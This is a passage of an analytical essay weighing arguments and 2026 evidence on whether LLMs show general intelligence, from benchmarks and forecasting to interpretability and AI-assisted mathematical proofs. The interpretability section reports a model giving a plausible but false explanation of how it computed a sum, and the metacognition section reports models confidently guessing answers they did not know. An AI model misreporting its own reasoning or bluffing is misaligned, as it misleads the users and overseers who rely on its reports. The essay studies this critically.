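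The models did well alone, but that doesn't mean the participants were at fault, because part of a doctor's job is finding out what is wrong with someone who doesn't know which symptoms matter. Bean and colleagues point out that doctors interview patients for this reason, and these models mostly didn't do it well. The experiment had no group of participants who exchanged typed messages with a doctor, so nobody can say how far below human level the models were at this task, or whether they were below it at all.

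The experiment also supports the essay by showing a modest kind of generalization. The doctors had written new scenarios, so the models could not have seen them in training, but the models still named a relevant condition nearly every time.

The models in the study are also old. Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, before most people used models that reason at length before answering. The researchers expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks, but they don't know whether people who use those models will do any better.

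Later evidence from medicine is mixed. Medical Economics' *Medical AI scores high on exams but stumbles on real patient care* (2026) describes BRIDGE, a benchmark that the hospital group Mass General Brigham built from health records, case reports and consultations. Top models can score about 92 on medical exams, but the best result on BRIDGE was 44.8%. The exams and BRIDGE use different tasks and scoring, and 44.8% means little without a doctor's score for comparison. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in Nature Medicine, lists trials in which LLMs matched or outperformed clinicians on selected reasoning tasks. Most of those trials used written cases, and according to the comment's supplement, the trials don't establish that the systems are safe or effective for real patients.

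### Games without instructions

If high scores came only from memory and practice on similar questions, models should do badly on tests that rule out both. The ARC Prize Foundation tries to build such tests. Its ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games without instructions. The player has to work out by trial and error what the controls do and what the goal is, and then reach it.

When the foundation launched the test in March 2026, it reported in *ARC-AGI-3* that people could solve all the games, while the best AI models scored under 1%. That was less than two months after the essay, so it is about as direct a test of the essay's claim as one could ask for. Working out an unfamiliar game is an ordinary human ability, and at the time the models almost completely lacked it. (The result is about people as a group, and any one player might have got stuck somewhere.)

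By November, however, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to the foundation's results, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%, as Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models.

The adapted setup gives some support to Quattrociocchi and colleagues' claim that LLMs depend on human scaffolding and on tuning for particular tasks, since changing the software around the model raised the score by 30 points. A person playing an unfamiliar game doesn't need an engineer to adapt the screen first. Developers also had eight months to train models on games of this general kind, and the test is famous enough that some of them very probably did.

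Still, the standard setup had no such adaptation, and 70% or 79% is far above 1%. Practice on similar games can teach a model to explore, to notice what an action changes and to give up on a bad theory, but it can't supply the rules of a game the model has never seen. People also get better at new games by playing old ones. If training on many games makes a model good at unfamiliar ones, it has gained some of the flexibility that the rebuttal says is missing, at least within games.

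### Questions about the future

Forecasting contests use questions about the real world whose answers don't exist yet, so forecasters can't have memorized them. A typical question on the forecasting site Metaculus might be whether a central bank will cut interest rates before a certain date. Forecasters give a probability, and a confident mistake lowers their score much more than a hesitant one.

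*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, 2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on questions from May to August 2026. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap had been similarly small in the spring, but a year before that it was 20 points. In the Metaculus Cup, a separate contest open to both people and machines, AI systems took the top two places in September. No AI had won it before, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026).

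This is difficult to reconcile with the rebuttal's view that good scores often reveal little about how well a system copes with "novelty, uncertainty, or shifting objectives". Forecasting requires dealing with uncertainty and a good deal of novelty. A system whose forecasts merely sounded plausible would do much worse than professionals over a few hundred questions.

The forecasting task has a fixed objective, because someone else has already chosen the question, worded it precisely and set the rule for settling it. In real life, much of a good analyst's work is realizing which question matters. Engineers also decide how the bots search for news and combine several forecasts, so the tie is between professional forecasters and a combination of LLMs and human engineering.

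### Insufficient evidence, or no flexibility?

The claim that benchmark scores are insufficient evidence of general intelligence still holds. SWE-bench Verified partly measured what models remembered. The leader on one version of Terminal-Bench did poorly on a later one. Bean and colleagues found that models' scores on medical exams were almost no help in predicting how well people would do when using the same models.

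Chen and colleagues don't quite deny this claim, since they say that no single test is decisive and rely on the variety of the evidence. But variety helps only if the tests can go wrong independently. A dozen benchmarks that all lean toward mathematics, and that developers all train their models for, are much weaker evidence than a dozen unrelated successes. The essay would have been stronger with fewer exams and more evidence from situations that nobody had prepared the models for.

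The claim that AI models have no flexibility has held up less well. It had good support in early 2026, when the best models could barely start games that people can solve. By November it was no longer tenable in that form, because models had worked out most of a set of unfamiliar games and kept up with professional forecasters, which they could not have done without some ability to handle novelty.

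The remaining claim is one of degree, that the models' flexibility is narrower and less even than a person's. The 49.1% score on FrontierCode fits this claim, as do the results on swapped medical pictures, if current models still fail on them. But low scores can mislead just as high ones can. GPT-4o scored 3.4% because it declined to guess, and SWE-bench Verified marked some working programs as wrong. Critics who discount high scores until someone has checked the test should do the same with low ones.

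The rebuttal's case is stronger on reliability. A forecasting contest rewards good judgment on average, but the person with a brain hemorrhage whose chatbot recommended a dark room needed correct advice that time. An average also would not show that someone else received the opposite advice for the same symptoms. Human doctors are inconsistent too, so the essay's authors could reply that inconsistency does not rule out general intelligence. To compare the two, researchers could describe the same cases in different words to doctors and to current models, and count how often each gives contradictory advice. Neither medical study made that comparison.

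## Does it matter how a system arrives at its answers?

Quattrociocchi and colleagues also argue that similar behavior can come from very different processes, so a system that gives the right answer need not have the ability a person would use to find it. This argument would still apply if models did well in every unfamiliar situation anyone tried. If they are right, the essay relies on the wrong kind of evidence.

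The three authors make two claims here and don't always distinguish them. The first is that knowing how a system arrives at its answers helps predict how well it will do on new questions. A student who has memorized last year's answers and a student who understands the subject get the same mark on last year's exam but very different marks on this year's. The second claim is that a system with the wrong sort of process would not be intelligent even if it never failed at anything. Chen and colleagues can accept the first claim and run more tests, but they have to reject the second because they deny that a general intelligence must work the way a human mind does.

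### Behaviorism and the pigeons

Behaviorists studied how animals and people respond to what happens to them, and left out thoughts and feelings because other people can't observe them. Some philosophers went further and held that being intelligent simply means being disposed to behave in certain ways. Block, the philosopher who challenged the Turing test with an imaginary look-up machine, objects that even ordinary descriptions of behavior assume something about the mind. The arm movements we describe as throwing a ball might be a dance to shake off ants if they had a different mental cause. He regards Turing's test as an especially influential behaviorist definition of intelligence. In the discussion at Daily Nous, Patrick Lin thought the essay depended on both behaviorism and the Turing test, "which would be a huge liability".

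The rebuttal illustrates the danger with an experiment that Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland published in 1964. Over several months, they showed five pigeons more than 1,200 color slides. Roughly half the slides included at least one person, at varying distances, in varied clothes and poses, and sometimes partly hidden. When a slide showed a person, pecking a key sometimes earned the bird food. Herrnstein, Loveland and Cable (1976) later recalled that the pigeons learned the task "rapidly and well", and that they also responded differently to new pictures with and without people.

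Quattrociocchi and colleagues write that this performance does not imply "abstraction, transfer, or flexible reasoning beyond the trained context". Herrnstein and Loveland drew almost the opposite conclusion, that an animal "readily forms a broad and complex concept" when it needs one. In *Visual categories and concepts in the avian brain* (2022), a review of later research, Pusch, Clark and colleagues treat the birds' success with new photographs as a sign that they had learned an open-ended category and not just memorized slides. But the review distinguishes a category, whose members look alike, from a concept, which can cover things with no visible feature in common, and the 1964 pigeons needed only a category.

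There is good evidence that pigeons don't find people in photographs quite as humans do. They can still sort familiar photographs after experimenters cut them into small squares and shuffle the pieces, so they must rely partly on small patches of color and brightness. According to Pusch and colleagues, pigeons also cope less well than humans when an object changes size or the viewpoint shifts. A simple computer model reproduces most of their behavior by strengthening the link between a visual feature and a peck whenever that feature predicts food. But some pigeons have correctly picked out unfamiliar people pasted onto backgrounds that had never led to food. Those birds were responding to the person, or at least to something about them.

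Pigeons can probably learn abstract relations too. In one experiment that Pusch and colleagues describe, birds had to judge whether two pictures were the same or different. Birds that practiced daily on 152 pairs, drawn from 232 pictures, could apply the rule to new pictures. Birds with a much smaller training set could not, and seem to have learned the examples instead of the rule. This complicates the rebuttal's use of pigeons to warn against crediting LLMs with abstraction, especially since LLMs train on far more varied material than any pigeon does.

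Researchers found this out by changing the pictures and counting pecks. The pigeons are a good reason not to trust one kind of success, but they don't show that behavior is the wrong kind of evidence, since further behavior revealed how the birds differ from people.

### A machine that looks up every answer

The philosophical version of the argument tries to show that no amount of further testing could settle the question. Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* defends psychologism, the view that whether behavior is intelligent depends on the internal processing behind it. In his example, programmers write down every sensible conversation of a certain length, say an hour, and store them in a machine. When the interrogator types "How was your weekend?", the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with those words and sends the next line. It repeats the search after every message. The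 machine would pass any Turing test of that length, but all the intelligence in its answers came from the programmers. Block concludes that two systems could behave alike in every actual and possible situation even though only one of them was intelligent.

Tim Maudlin uses the same example against the essay's one-line definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all human cognitive tasks. Maudlin writes that a large enough table could perform any task done through a keyboard and nobody would call it intelligent, so the definition "fails immediately".

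The obvious reply is that nobody could build the table. English text carries roughly one bit of information per character, because most letters are easy to guess from the ones before. An interrogator who types only 100 words, or about 500 characters, could therefore have typed around 2^500 sensible messages, or about 3 × 10^150. The observable universe has about 10^80 atoms, so a table with an entry for each message would not fit even if every atom could hold a trillion entries.

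In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, Shieber (2007) uses considerations of this kind to reconcile two views that he thinks are both well founded. Most philosophers agree that passing a Turing test can't guarantee intelligence, yet it is hard to believe that a machine could pass one without having any. He reconciles them by asking for slightly less than logical proof, as he also does in a shorter paper (Shieber, 2006). On weak assumptions about what anyone could physically build, a pass can be statistical proof of intelligence, and he thinks the difference between statistical and logical proof has no practical importance.

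Maudlin thinks this reply misses the point. He says that the table shows an unintelligent system could give the right answers, that the size of such a system is a separate question, and that LLMs have now proved it "need not be bigger than the visible universe". But that last claim assumes LLMs are unintelligent, which is what he needs to show. Size also matters more than he allows, because a system that answers far more questions than it could store answers for must work its answers out from regularities in what it has learned. LLMs therefore can't be pure look-up tables, though the regularities they rely on could still be shallow.

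*Behaviorism and psychologism* raises another objection to Block's argument. It agrees that his machine is unintelligent but argues that its use of language already shows this, so there is no need to look inside. For example, a table that programmers finished last year couldn't comment on this morning's news.

The look-up table causes a different problem for the essay. Salvaggio says that the essay's claim comes from *functionalism*, and the essay does call intelligence a "functional property". Unlike behaviorism, functionalism identifies a mental state by its causes and effects, including other mental states, so the system's internal organization counts. Block explains in *Troubles with Functionalism* that functionalists accuse behaviorists of attributing mental properties to things that don't have them. Chen and colleagues can therefore say that the table is unintelligent because it has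 the wrong organization. But if organization matters, they should also consider how LLMs are organized, and nearly all their evidence is about what LLMs do.

### Evidence from how a machine came about

Maudlin also has a better argument, which doesn't depend on the table. A shopper can tell at a glance that the fruit in a grocery store grew on a plant. If the shopper learned that many people had spent a lot of time making imitation fruit, and that some of it might be on the shelf, a glance would no longer be enough. Maudlin thinks people are in the same position with LLMs. People attribute intelligence to one another because they have good reason to think others produce answers in roughly the way they do. A computer did not grow up or go to school, and a large team of engineers built it. Maudlin would be more willing to trust the same behavior in a silicon-based alien, because the alien would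 presumably have evolved.

This answers the charge of bias, since a thing's origin is evidence about it. A commenter then asked Maudlin whether he would ever count a system that worked very differently from people as intelligent on the basis of its performance alone. "No, of course not," he replied. The fruit example doesn't support so strong a claim. A suspicious shopper can cut the fruit open or plant its seeds. Similarly, knowing that developers train LLMs on human writing is a good reason to demand evidence that imitation can't explain, and to look inside the model where possible, but not to decide beforehand that no performance could be enough.

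In *AI and the human mind*, a letter Nature printed in April, Alfredo Vannacci (2026) argues that to establish AGI, someone would have to show that a system's mechanism alone cannot fully account for its behavior. Chen and colleagues treat people and LLMs as two black boxes and compare their outputs, a symmetry Vannacci calls "fictitious". In his view, intelligence is the only available explanation of human behavior, because nobody fully understands how the human mind works and the concept of intelligence comes from human beings. Engineers built LLMs, however, and know that they work by statistically optimizing next-word prediction. Vannacci thinks this mechanism explains what LLMs do without any need for understanding or intelligence.

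In a longer article in Italian, Vannacci concedes that the complexity of LLMs often makes it hard to trace how one produced a particular answer, but he denies that this makes them mysterious. He also says that the proof he asks for is not impossible in principle. But everything a computer does can be fully explained by its program and hardware, so it is hard to see how any computer could meet his standard. People might one day fail it too. If neuroscientists worked out exactly how brain cells produce speech, humans would also have a known generative mechanism, and nobody would conclude that they had never been intelligent.

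The mechanism Vannacci describes also explains less than he suggests. Natural selection produced the human brain, but it doesn't explain how a person solves an equation. Similarly, the rule that developers use to train a network doesn't reveal what the network has learned to do to satisfy that rule.

Salvaggio is more concerned with developers' aims. He describes an LLM as a system that engineers designed "for the explicit task of deceiving functionalists". He argues that if they build a system to produce the outward signs of thought, it is circular to use those signs to test whether it thinks. He would say that a model behaves *as if* it knows the law, and leave open whether it does.

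This is a fair criticism where the only test is whether the text seems right to a reader, because developers do train models on people's ratings of their answers. It has much less force where there is another test. Salvaggio grants this for programming, where code either runs or doesn't, so there is little difference between seeming able and being able. He contrasts this with consoling a lonely person or writing about police brutality, where the words are supposed to convey somebody's presence or experience. This distinction between tasks is useful, but it doesn't separate intelligent systems from unintelligent ones, since a person who has never encountered police violence couldn't write from experience of it either.

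### How models and people judge news sites

The rebuttal's main evidence that LLMs and people reach the same answers in different ways is an experiment by Quattrociocchi's own group. In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) asked six models to judge whether news sites were reliable. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek V3. From an initial 7,715 English-language sites, the researchers kept the 2,286 that they could download and that all six models had classified in the required format. Each model received the text of a site's homepage, without examples or a definition of "reliable". It had to label the site reliable or unreliable, place it on a political scale from left to right, and list keywords to explain its decision.

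Loru and colleagues compared the labels with ratings from NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC), two organizations that employ trained people to assess news sources. In a separate experiment, they compared a system of LLM agents with 50 members of the public.

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Six models and NewsGuard, 1,098 unreliable sites | Agreement of 85% to 97%, depending on the model |
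| Six models and NewsGuard, 1,188 reliable sites | GPT-4o mini called 32% of them unreliable and Llama 4 Maverick 35%, far more than the other models |
| Six models and MBFC, sites of high or low credibility | Agreement often above 90% |
| Six models and MBFC, sites of medium credibility | Models disagreed with one another; GPT-4o mini called 75% unreliable and Llama 4 Maverick 77% |
| LLM agents and the public, sites the public called reliable | Agents called 77% of them unreliable |

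Among the sites that NewsGuard rated reliable, the models wrongly rejected right-leaning ones more often than others. Loru and colleagues suggest that extremist language and misinformation often appear together in the training data, so the models confuse legitimate right-leaning journalism with conspiracy sites that use some of the same words. They don't think the models have political preferences. The keywords that the models picked from the pages of unreliable sites fit their explanation, since "Trump", "Biden" and "deep state" were prominent among them.

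The models also did nearly as well when they were given only a site's web address. On a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, Gemini scored 0.78 with the address alone and 0.86 with the homepage, and GPT-4o mini scored 0.77 and 0.79. They evidently relied more on what they had learned about the outlets in training than on what was on the page. A well-read person could do much the same for a familiar outlet such as the BBC. But a model that relied on a site's reputation would not provide a fresh assessment of what the site publishes now.

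For the comparison with the public, Loru and colleagues recruited 50 Italian speakers with no training in assessing sources. The participants chose the five most important of six criteria and ranked them. Each then looked at six Italian news sites, read up to two articles on each, rated the site on the chosen criteria and said whether or not it was reliable. Agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash followed the same steps. The participants covered 37 sites in total, but some blocked the agents, which left 27 for the comparison.

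The agents recognized every site that NewsGuard considered unreliable, though they rejected many of the reliable ones. The participants did no better than chance on either kind. Both groups usually ranked factual accuracy first among the criteria. The agents also consistently ranked transparency about who owns the site in their top three, while the participants rarely chose it and often put it last. The participants cared more about manipulative language and professional writing.

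So the agents and these people do differ, but not in the people's favor. Loru and colleagues note that professional fact-checkers look into who owns a site, whereas untrained readers often go by "surface-level cues". Quattrociocchi and colleagues complain that LLMs substitute plausible appearances for evidence, but in this experiment the people gave more weight to appearances than the agents did, at least in the criteria they chose.

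The experiment also can't reveal much about the processes behind the answers. When people and agents both ranked accuracy first, Loru and colleagues took the human choice as probably reflecting deliberate reasoning and the agents' choice as a product of word associations, but they measured neither process. They offer the explanation for the models cautiously, based on the keywords and the results with web addresses, which are also outputs. Such evidence gives little support to an argument that outputs reveal little about the underlying process.

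### The rebuttal's account of overconfidence

Quattrociocchi and colleagues make two claims about this study that the article's main text does not support. They write that LLMs "often matched human evaluators in their final classifications". The models did often match NewsGuard's and MBFC's professional ratings, but the 50 people who followed the same procedure disagreed with the agents about 77% of the sites they considered reliable.

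The rebuttal also claims that human evaluators often withheld firm judgment on controversial sources with mixed evidence, citing uncertainty or the consequences of a mistake. The models supposedly gave confident verdicts on the same sources, even when the input explicitly mentioned the uncertainty. The main text of Loru and colleagues' article reports no measure of confidence for either group and describes no test in which the researchers marked evidence as uncertain. The human evaluators also couldn't withhold judgment, because they had to answer yes or no.

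The result closest to showing overconfidence is that the models disagreed with MBFC and with one another about sites of medium credibility. But the models had only two labels to choose from, so their answers could have been confident mistakes or reluctant choices. LLMs may well be overconfident, but the claim needs other evidence.

### Epistemia and the seven fault lines

Loru and colleagues call what they think they found *epistemia*, the illusion of knowledge that arises when plausible text takes the place of checking. In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) develop the idea into a general theory. They divide human judgment into seven stages and think LLMs do something different at each one, a difference they call a "fault line."

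| Fault line | People | LLMs, according to the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Start from perception and social experience | Start from text |
| Parsing | Make sense of a whole situation | Cut text into pieces mechanically |
| Experience | Draw on memories, concepts and an intuitive grasp of objects and minds | Draw on statistical associations between words |
| Motivation | Have emotions, goals and values | Have no aims of their own |
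| Causality | Reason about causes and about what would have happened otherwise | Rely on surface correlations |
| Metacognition | Notice uncertainty and can suspend judgment | Must always produce an answer |
| Value | Make judgments that express what they care about and have real consequences for them | Predict the next word, with nothing at stake |

Some of these differences are plain facts. An LLM has no childhood memories, and it doesn't lose a friend or a job when it gives a wrong answer. Others are testable claims about ability. For example, Quattrociocchi and his co-authors write that an LLM reading a transcript may take the threat "say that again and see what happens" as a neutral remark. They acknowledge that newer models recognize tone better, though usually less well than people and not very reliably, and that some models now accept images, sound and video. But they call this access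 to the world "derivative" because the model doesn't explore anything with a body.

The paper's theoretical argument is that generating text is a random walk, in which the model draws each word from a probability distribution that depends on the text so far. Nothing in this procedure compares a sentence with the world. True and false sentences come from the same distribution, so the paper treats hallucination as the normal result of the process and true statements as cases where the probabilities happen to match the facts. It says that a bigger model "sharpens likelihood, not validity", meaning that the probabilities improve but the model still doesn't check whether a sentence is true.

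This accurately describes the last step, in which the model picks a word, but it leaves out how the network arrives at P, which is the question here. Take Turing's sum, 34,957 plus 70,764. If a model gives nearly all the probability to the digits of 105,721, and does equally well with sums that aren't in its training data, something in the network must be doing the addition. Calling the output a walk on a graph doesn't rule that out. People also speak one word at a time, and that doesn't settle how they think.

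The paper also holds that epistemia "does not depend on error rates". Even when a system is accurate, the paper argues, users are harmed because they receive a finished answer and don't judge for themselves. That may be true, but it is a claim about users and has no bearing on whether the system is intelligent. It would apply equally to someone who believed everything in a good encyclopedia.

### Can a model decline to answer?

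Metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking, is the easiest fault line to check. In the fault-lines paper, Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that LLMs lack it entirely. They write that a model cannot realize that it doesn't know something, and that when it outputs "I'm not sure" it is only producing words. They think this makes hallucination unavoidable.

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, uses a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience to measure how often a model gives a wrong answer when it could have admitted that it didn't know. The firm reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. It had reported rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, also from Google, in *Gemini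 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026).

Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly, which supports the rebuttal's general picture much better than the news study does. A person who guessed that often, with no warning, would be a poor source of facts. But Argon guessed on only 4% of such questions, which is incompatible with the claim that LLMs must always produce an answer. All these models generate text one piece at a time, so the large difference between them must come from how their developers trained and set them up, not from a limit that all LLMs share.

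A low rate doesn't prove that a model knows what it knows, because a model that declined every question would score 0% and be useless. The rate has to be read together with the share of questions the model gets right, and it would help to know how human experts do on the same questions. Even so, the results show that products differ in how well they do something that was supposed to be impossible.

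### What researchers have found inside a model

If the process matters, the most direct approach is to examine it. Researchers in *interpretability* try to work out what the numbers inside a neural network represent and how they affect one another. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's models, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They looked for internal patterns that correspond to recognizable ideas, traced how some patterns activate others, and changed a pattern to see whether the answer changed as predicted.

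In one test, researchers asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found that a pattern for Texas became active on the way to the answer. When they replaced it with the pattern for California, the model answered "Sacramento". So the model had worked from the city to the state and then from the state to its capital, rather than relying only on a stored association between "Dallas", "capital" and "Austin", and the second step also worked for another state. In another test, patterns for possible rhyme words were active before the model began the second line of a rhyming couplet. When the researchers suppressed the pattern for one of these words, the model wrote a line that led to a different rhyme.

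They also found a pattern relevant to metacognition, active by default, that made the model decline questions about people. Familiar names switched it off, but a made-up name left it on, and the model answered that it didn't know. When the researchers artificially switched the pattern off, the model invented facts about the nonexistent person. They suggest that some ordinary hallucinations happen in a similar way, when a name is familiar enough to switch off the refusal but the model has little other information about the person. This mechanism is crude, closer to a feeling of recognition than to careful self-assessment, but it is an internal signal about the model's knowledge, and the fault-lines paper says no such signal exists.

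One result supports the rebuttal. To add 36 and 59, the model used two routes at once, one that estimated the size of the answer and one that worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked how it had done the sum, it described the method taught in schools, carrying the 1. People also misdescribe their own thinking, but this is a clear case of a model reaching a correct answer by an unexpected process and then giving a plausible but wrong explanation. The result is also a reason to be careful with Loru and colleagues' keywords, which are the models' own explanations of their verdicts.

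The study is limited because the model is now old, its developer did the research, and the method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried. A few well-understood cases can't show how the model does everything else, but they do show that "statistical approximation" and reasoning in steps are compatible, because in these cases the network predicted the next word by reasoning in steps. Vannacci could accept all these findings and reply that they are still part of the known mechanism. That is true, but researchers discovered them only by examining the network.

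Evidence of this kind is more useful to both sides than the look-up table. It gives Chen and colleagues some support for the view that good answers come from something better than memorized text, and it gives Quattrociocchi and colleagues a way to make their claim about prediction precise. For instance, if a merely familiar name can stop a model from being cautious, the model should make confident errors about people who are slightly famous, and anyone can test that without examining the model's internals.

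### Misplaced trust and authority

Quattrociocchi and colleagues end by warning that, as scientific and other institutions build AI into their decisions, people who overestimate what the systems can do may give them trust, responsibility and authority that they shouldn't have.

The psychology behind this worry is sound. In the fault-lines paper, Quattrociocchi and colleagues review studies showing that people treat easy, confident speech as a sign that the speaker is right. In a classic mock-trial experiment, jurors found confident witnesses more credible and more expert. This habit works fairly well with people, because someone who speaks fluently about a subject has usually spent time on it. An LLM can be equally fluent about everything, so its fluency doesn't help people distinguish what it knows from what it doesn't.

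Readers may not notice that a machine wrote a text. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) collected 2,318 judgments from 1,054 people about news texts, some written by humans and some by six different LLMs. The participants could not reliably tell them apart, even when the text came from a fairly small model. This does not prove that there was no difference, but any difference people could perceive must have been slight. People who said they knew the subject judged somewhat better, and everyone's accuracy fell after about 30 texts.

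People now use LLMs to judge texts as well as to write them. *Who Does What?*, a survey of research on how people and LLMs make decisions together, describes the growing use of LLMs as "judges" that score texts, often written by another LLM, for qualities such as accuracy, aggressiveness or political bias. Some of the studies it covers found that these scores correlate with human ones. Researchers usually treat such a correlation as sufficient reason to use the model in place of people.

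The rebuttal's distinction between output and process has a practical use here, whatever one thinks about AGI. Suppose a social media company had used one of Loru and colleagues' six models to decide which news sites to hide. If it had tested the model only on unreliable sites, it would have found at least 85% agreement with NewsGuard and probably been satisfied. It would then have hidden a disproportionate number of legitimate right-leaning outlets. An editor at one of those outlets who asked why would have received a fluent list of keywords, but someone at the company would still have had to judge whether those keywords justified hiding the site.

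## Do AI proofs of open problems count as general intelligence?

A model can't memorize the solution to a problem that nobody has solved, and a proof is either valid or not, however plausible it sounds. AI proofs of open problems should therefore avoid two of the main objections to high test scores. Quattrociocchi and colleagues knew of several such proofs in February 2026 but discounted them. They argued that some of the problems were obscure rather than deep, that the models had quickly searched and recombined existing techniques, and that this was not a "domain-general" way of solving problems. They appealed to Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, on the point about recombination, but gave no reference.

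### The Erdős problems

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, left a huge number of questions, many of them about whole numbers and networks. Thomas Bloom, now at the University of Manchester, found it hard to keep track of which ones people had solved. In early 2023 he put a couple of hundred on a website, according to Quanta Magazine (2026). The list has since grown to more than a thousand. "Open" on the site means only that nobody has found a published solution.

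AI first helped by finding forgotten solutions. According to Scientific American, the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney asked ChatGPT about one of the problems and got a reference to a paper that solved it. He and Mark Sellke of OpenAI then found lost solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another 11. AI tools helped move about 100 problems into the "solved" column in the months after October 2025, mostly through this kind of search.

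Original proofs followed in January 2026. The best known is for problem #728, about when one product of factorials divides another. GPT-5.2 Pro produced an informal argument. Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, then turned it into a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that one contributor to Bloom's site had often found earlier solutions to problems that AI seemed to have solved, but could not find one for this problem.

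Other cases were less impressive. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) points out that problem #397, which GPT-5.2 Pro also proved, had appeared in a 2012 selection test for China's mathematical olympiad team. In a study of 700 open Erdős problems, Google DeepMind's research agent Aletheia solved four on its own.

### What Tao said

In the same month, Tao wrote that AI had solved Erdős problem #728 "more or less autonomously" after some feedback on a first attempt, and he called this evidence of a "genuine increase in capability". But he added that people had found similar results with similar proofs, and that AI had used existing methods on other Erdős problems too.

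In another post, Tao wrote that the more of the work AI did, the easier or less novel the solution tended to be. When AI worked alone, its proofs were short and mostly followed a standard technique. When people and AI worked closely together, they sometimes reached "moderately complicated and novel solutions". In the most difficult papers, people did nearly all the mathematics and used AI for jobs such as writing code and finding references.

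He also warned against reading too much into a problem's age. According to The Decoder, he said that Erdős problems differ in difficulty by "several orders of magnitude" and that many of the easier ones had never been seriously studied. A problem may therefore have stayed open for decades because it received little attention.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues represent Tao fairly on the proofs that AI had found alone, but they leave out the collaborations that he thought had produced something new. He was also describing the Erdős proofs of that winter, not setting a limit on what LLMs could do.

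### The proofs from May to December

The problems that AI solved after the rebuttal appeared were much better known.

| 2026 | Problem | What it asks | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Erdős unit distance conjecture | How many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart? | An OpenAI model |
| September | Navier–Stokes problem | Can the standard equations for a smoothly flowing fluid break down after a finite time? | OpenAI |
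| September | Erdős–Sós conjecture | Must a network with enough links contain every branching pattern of a given size? | GPT-6 Astra |
| November | Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture | On most random inputs, must a classical computer come close to a quantum one in how little data it needs to read? | Physical Superintelligence, a startup, with an Anthropic model |
| November | Riemann hypothesis | How far can the number of primes stray from the usual estimate? | Levent Alpöge, with Claude |
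| December | Smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture | Is every smooth space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere smoothly identical to that sphere? | An OpenAI model |

On 6 October OpenAI also released hundreds of results at once, which mathematicians now call "The Drop". Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, counts 706 significant results. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarizes Quanta's coverage, which counted 377 and reported that most came from a single prompt. A single prompt leaves little room for human help beyond stating the problem, which weakens the rebuttal's claim that LLMs depend extensively on people to formulate tasks and to evaluate and correct the results.

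Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed their conjecture in a paper on the need for structure in quantum speedups. The conjecture implies that a quantum computer can solve a problem with exponentially fewer reads of its data than a classical one only if the data have some special structure, such as a repeating pattern.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger, and mathematicians have a good estimate of how many there are up to any number *x*. Up to a million, the estimate is about 78,628 and the true count is 78,498. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, limits how large this gap can get. One equivalent form is that for every *x* from 2,657 up,

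|P(x) − li(x)| < √x × ln(x) / (8π)

Here P(x) is the true count, li(x) is the estimate (the "logarithmic integral") and ln is the natural logarithm. When x is a million, the right-hand side is about 550 and the actual gap is about 130. Riemann's own version concerns the zeta function, which is closely tied to the primes. He conjectured that all the points where this function equals zero lie on one line, apart from an easily described set of exceptions.

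Levent Alpöge, a mathematician who works for Anthropic, announced on 20 November that he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. The proof also covers a generalization of the hypothesis to a family of related functions. He had spent months on the work, repeatedly steering an internal Anthropic model. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. In the blog post *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026), the number theorist Persiflage wasn't sure how much of the success came from Alpöge's skill with AI and how much from better models and more computing power, but assumed that both had helped.

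Alpöge published no ordinary paper, because written versions of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. He released 17 million lines of Lean code instead. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day. (Mathlib is Lean's shared library of checked mathematics.) Their reasons were:

- Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which was part of Mathlib.
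- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge had proved was exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Several separately written programs accepted the proof. Two of them come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false one.

These checks show that the proof is correct but not why it works. Tao (2026) wrote in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that, on a very early look, the proof seemed to use the full power of modern work in two large areas of mathematics, the Langlands program and arithmetic geometry. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta that it draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. The Lean and Mathlib communities mention "new ideas" in the proof but leave others to explain them.

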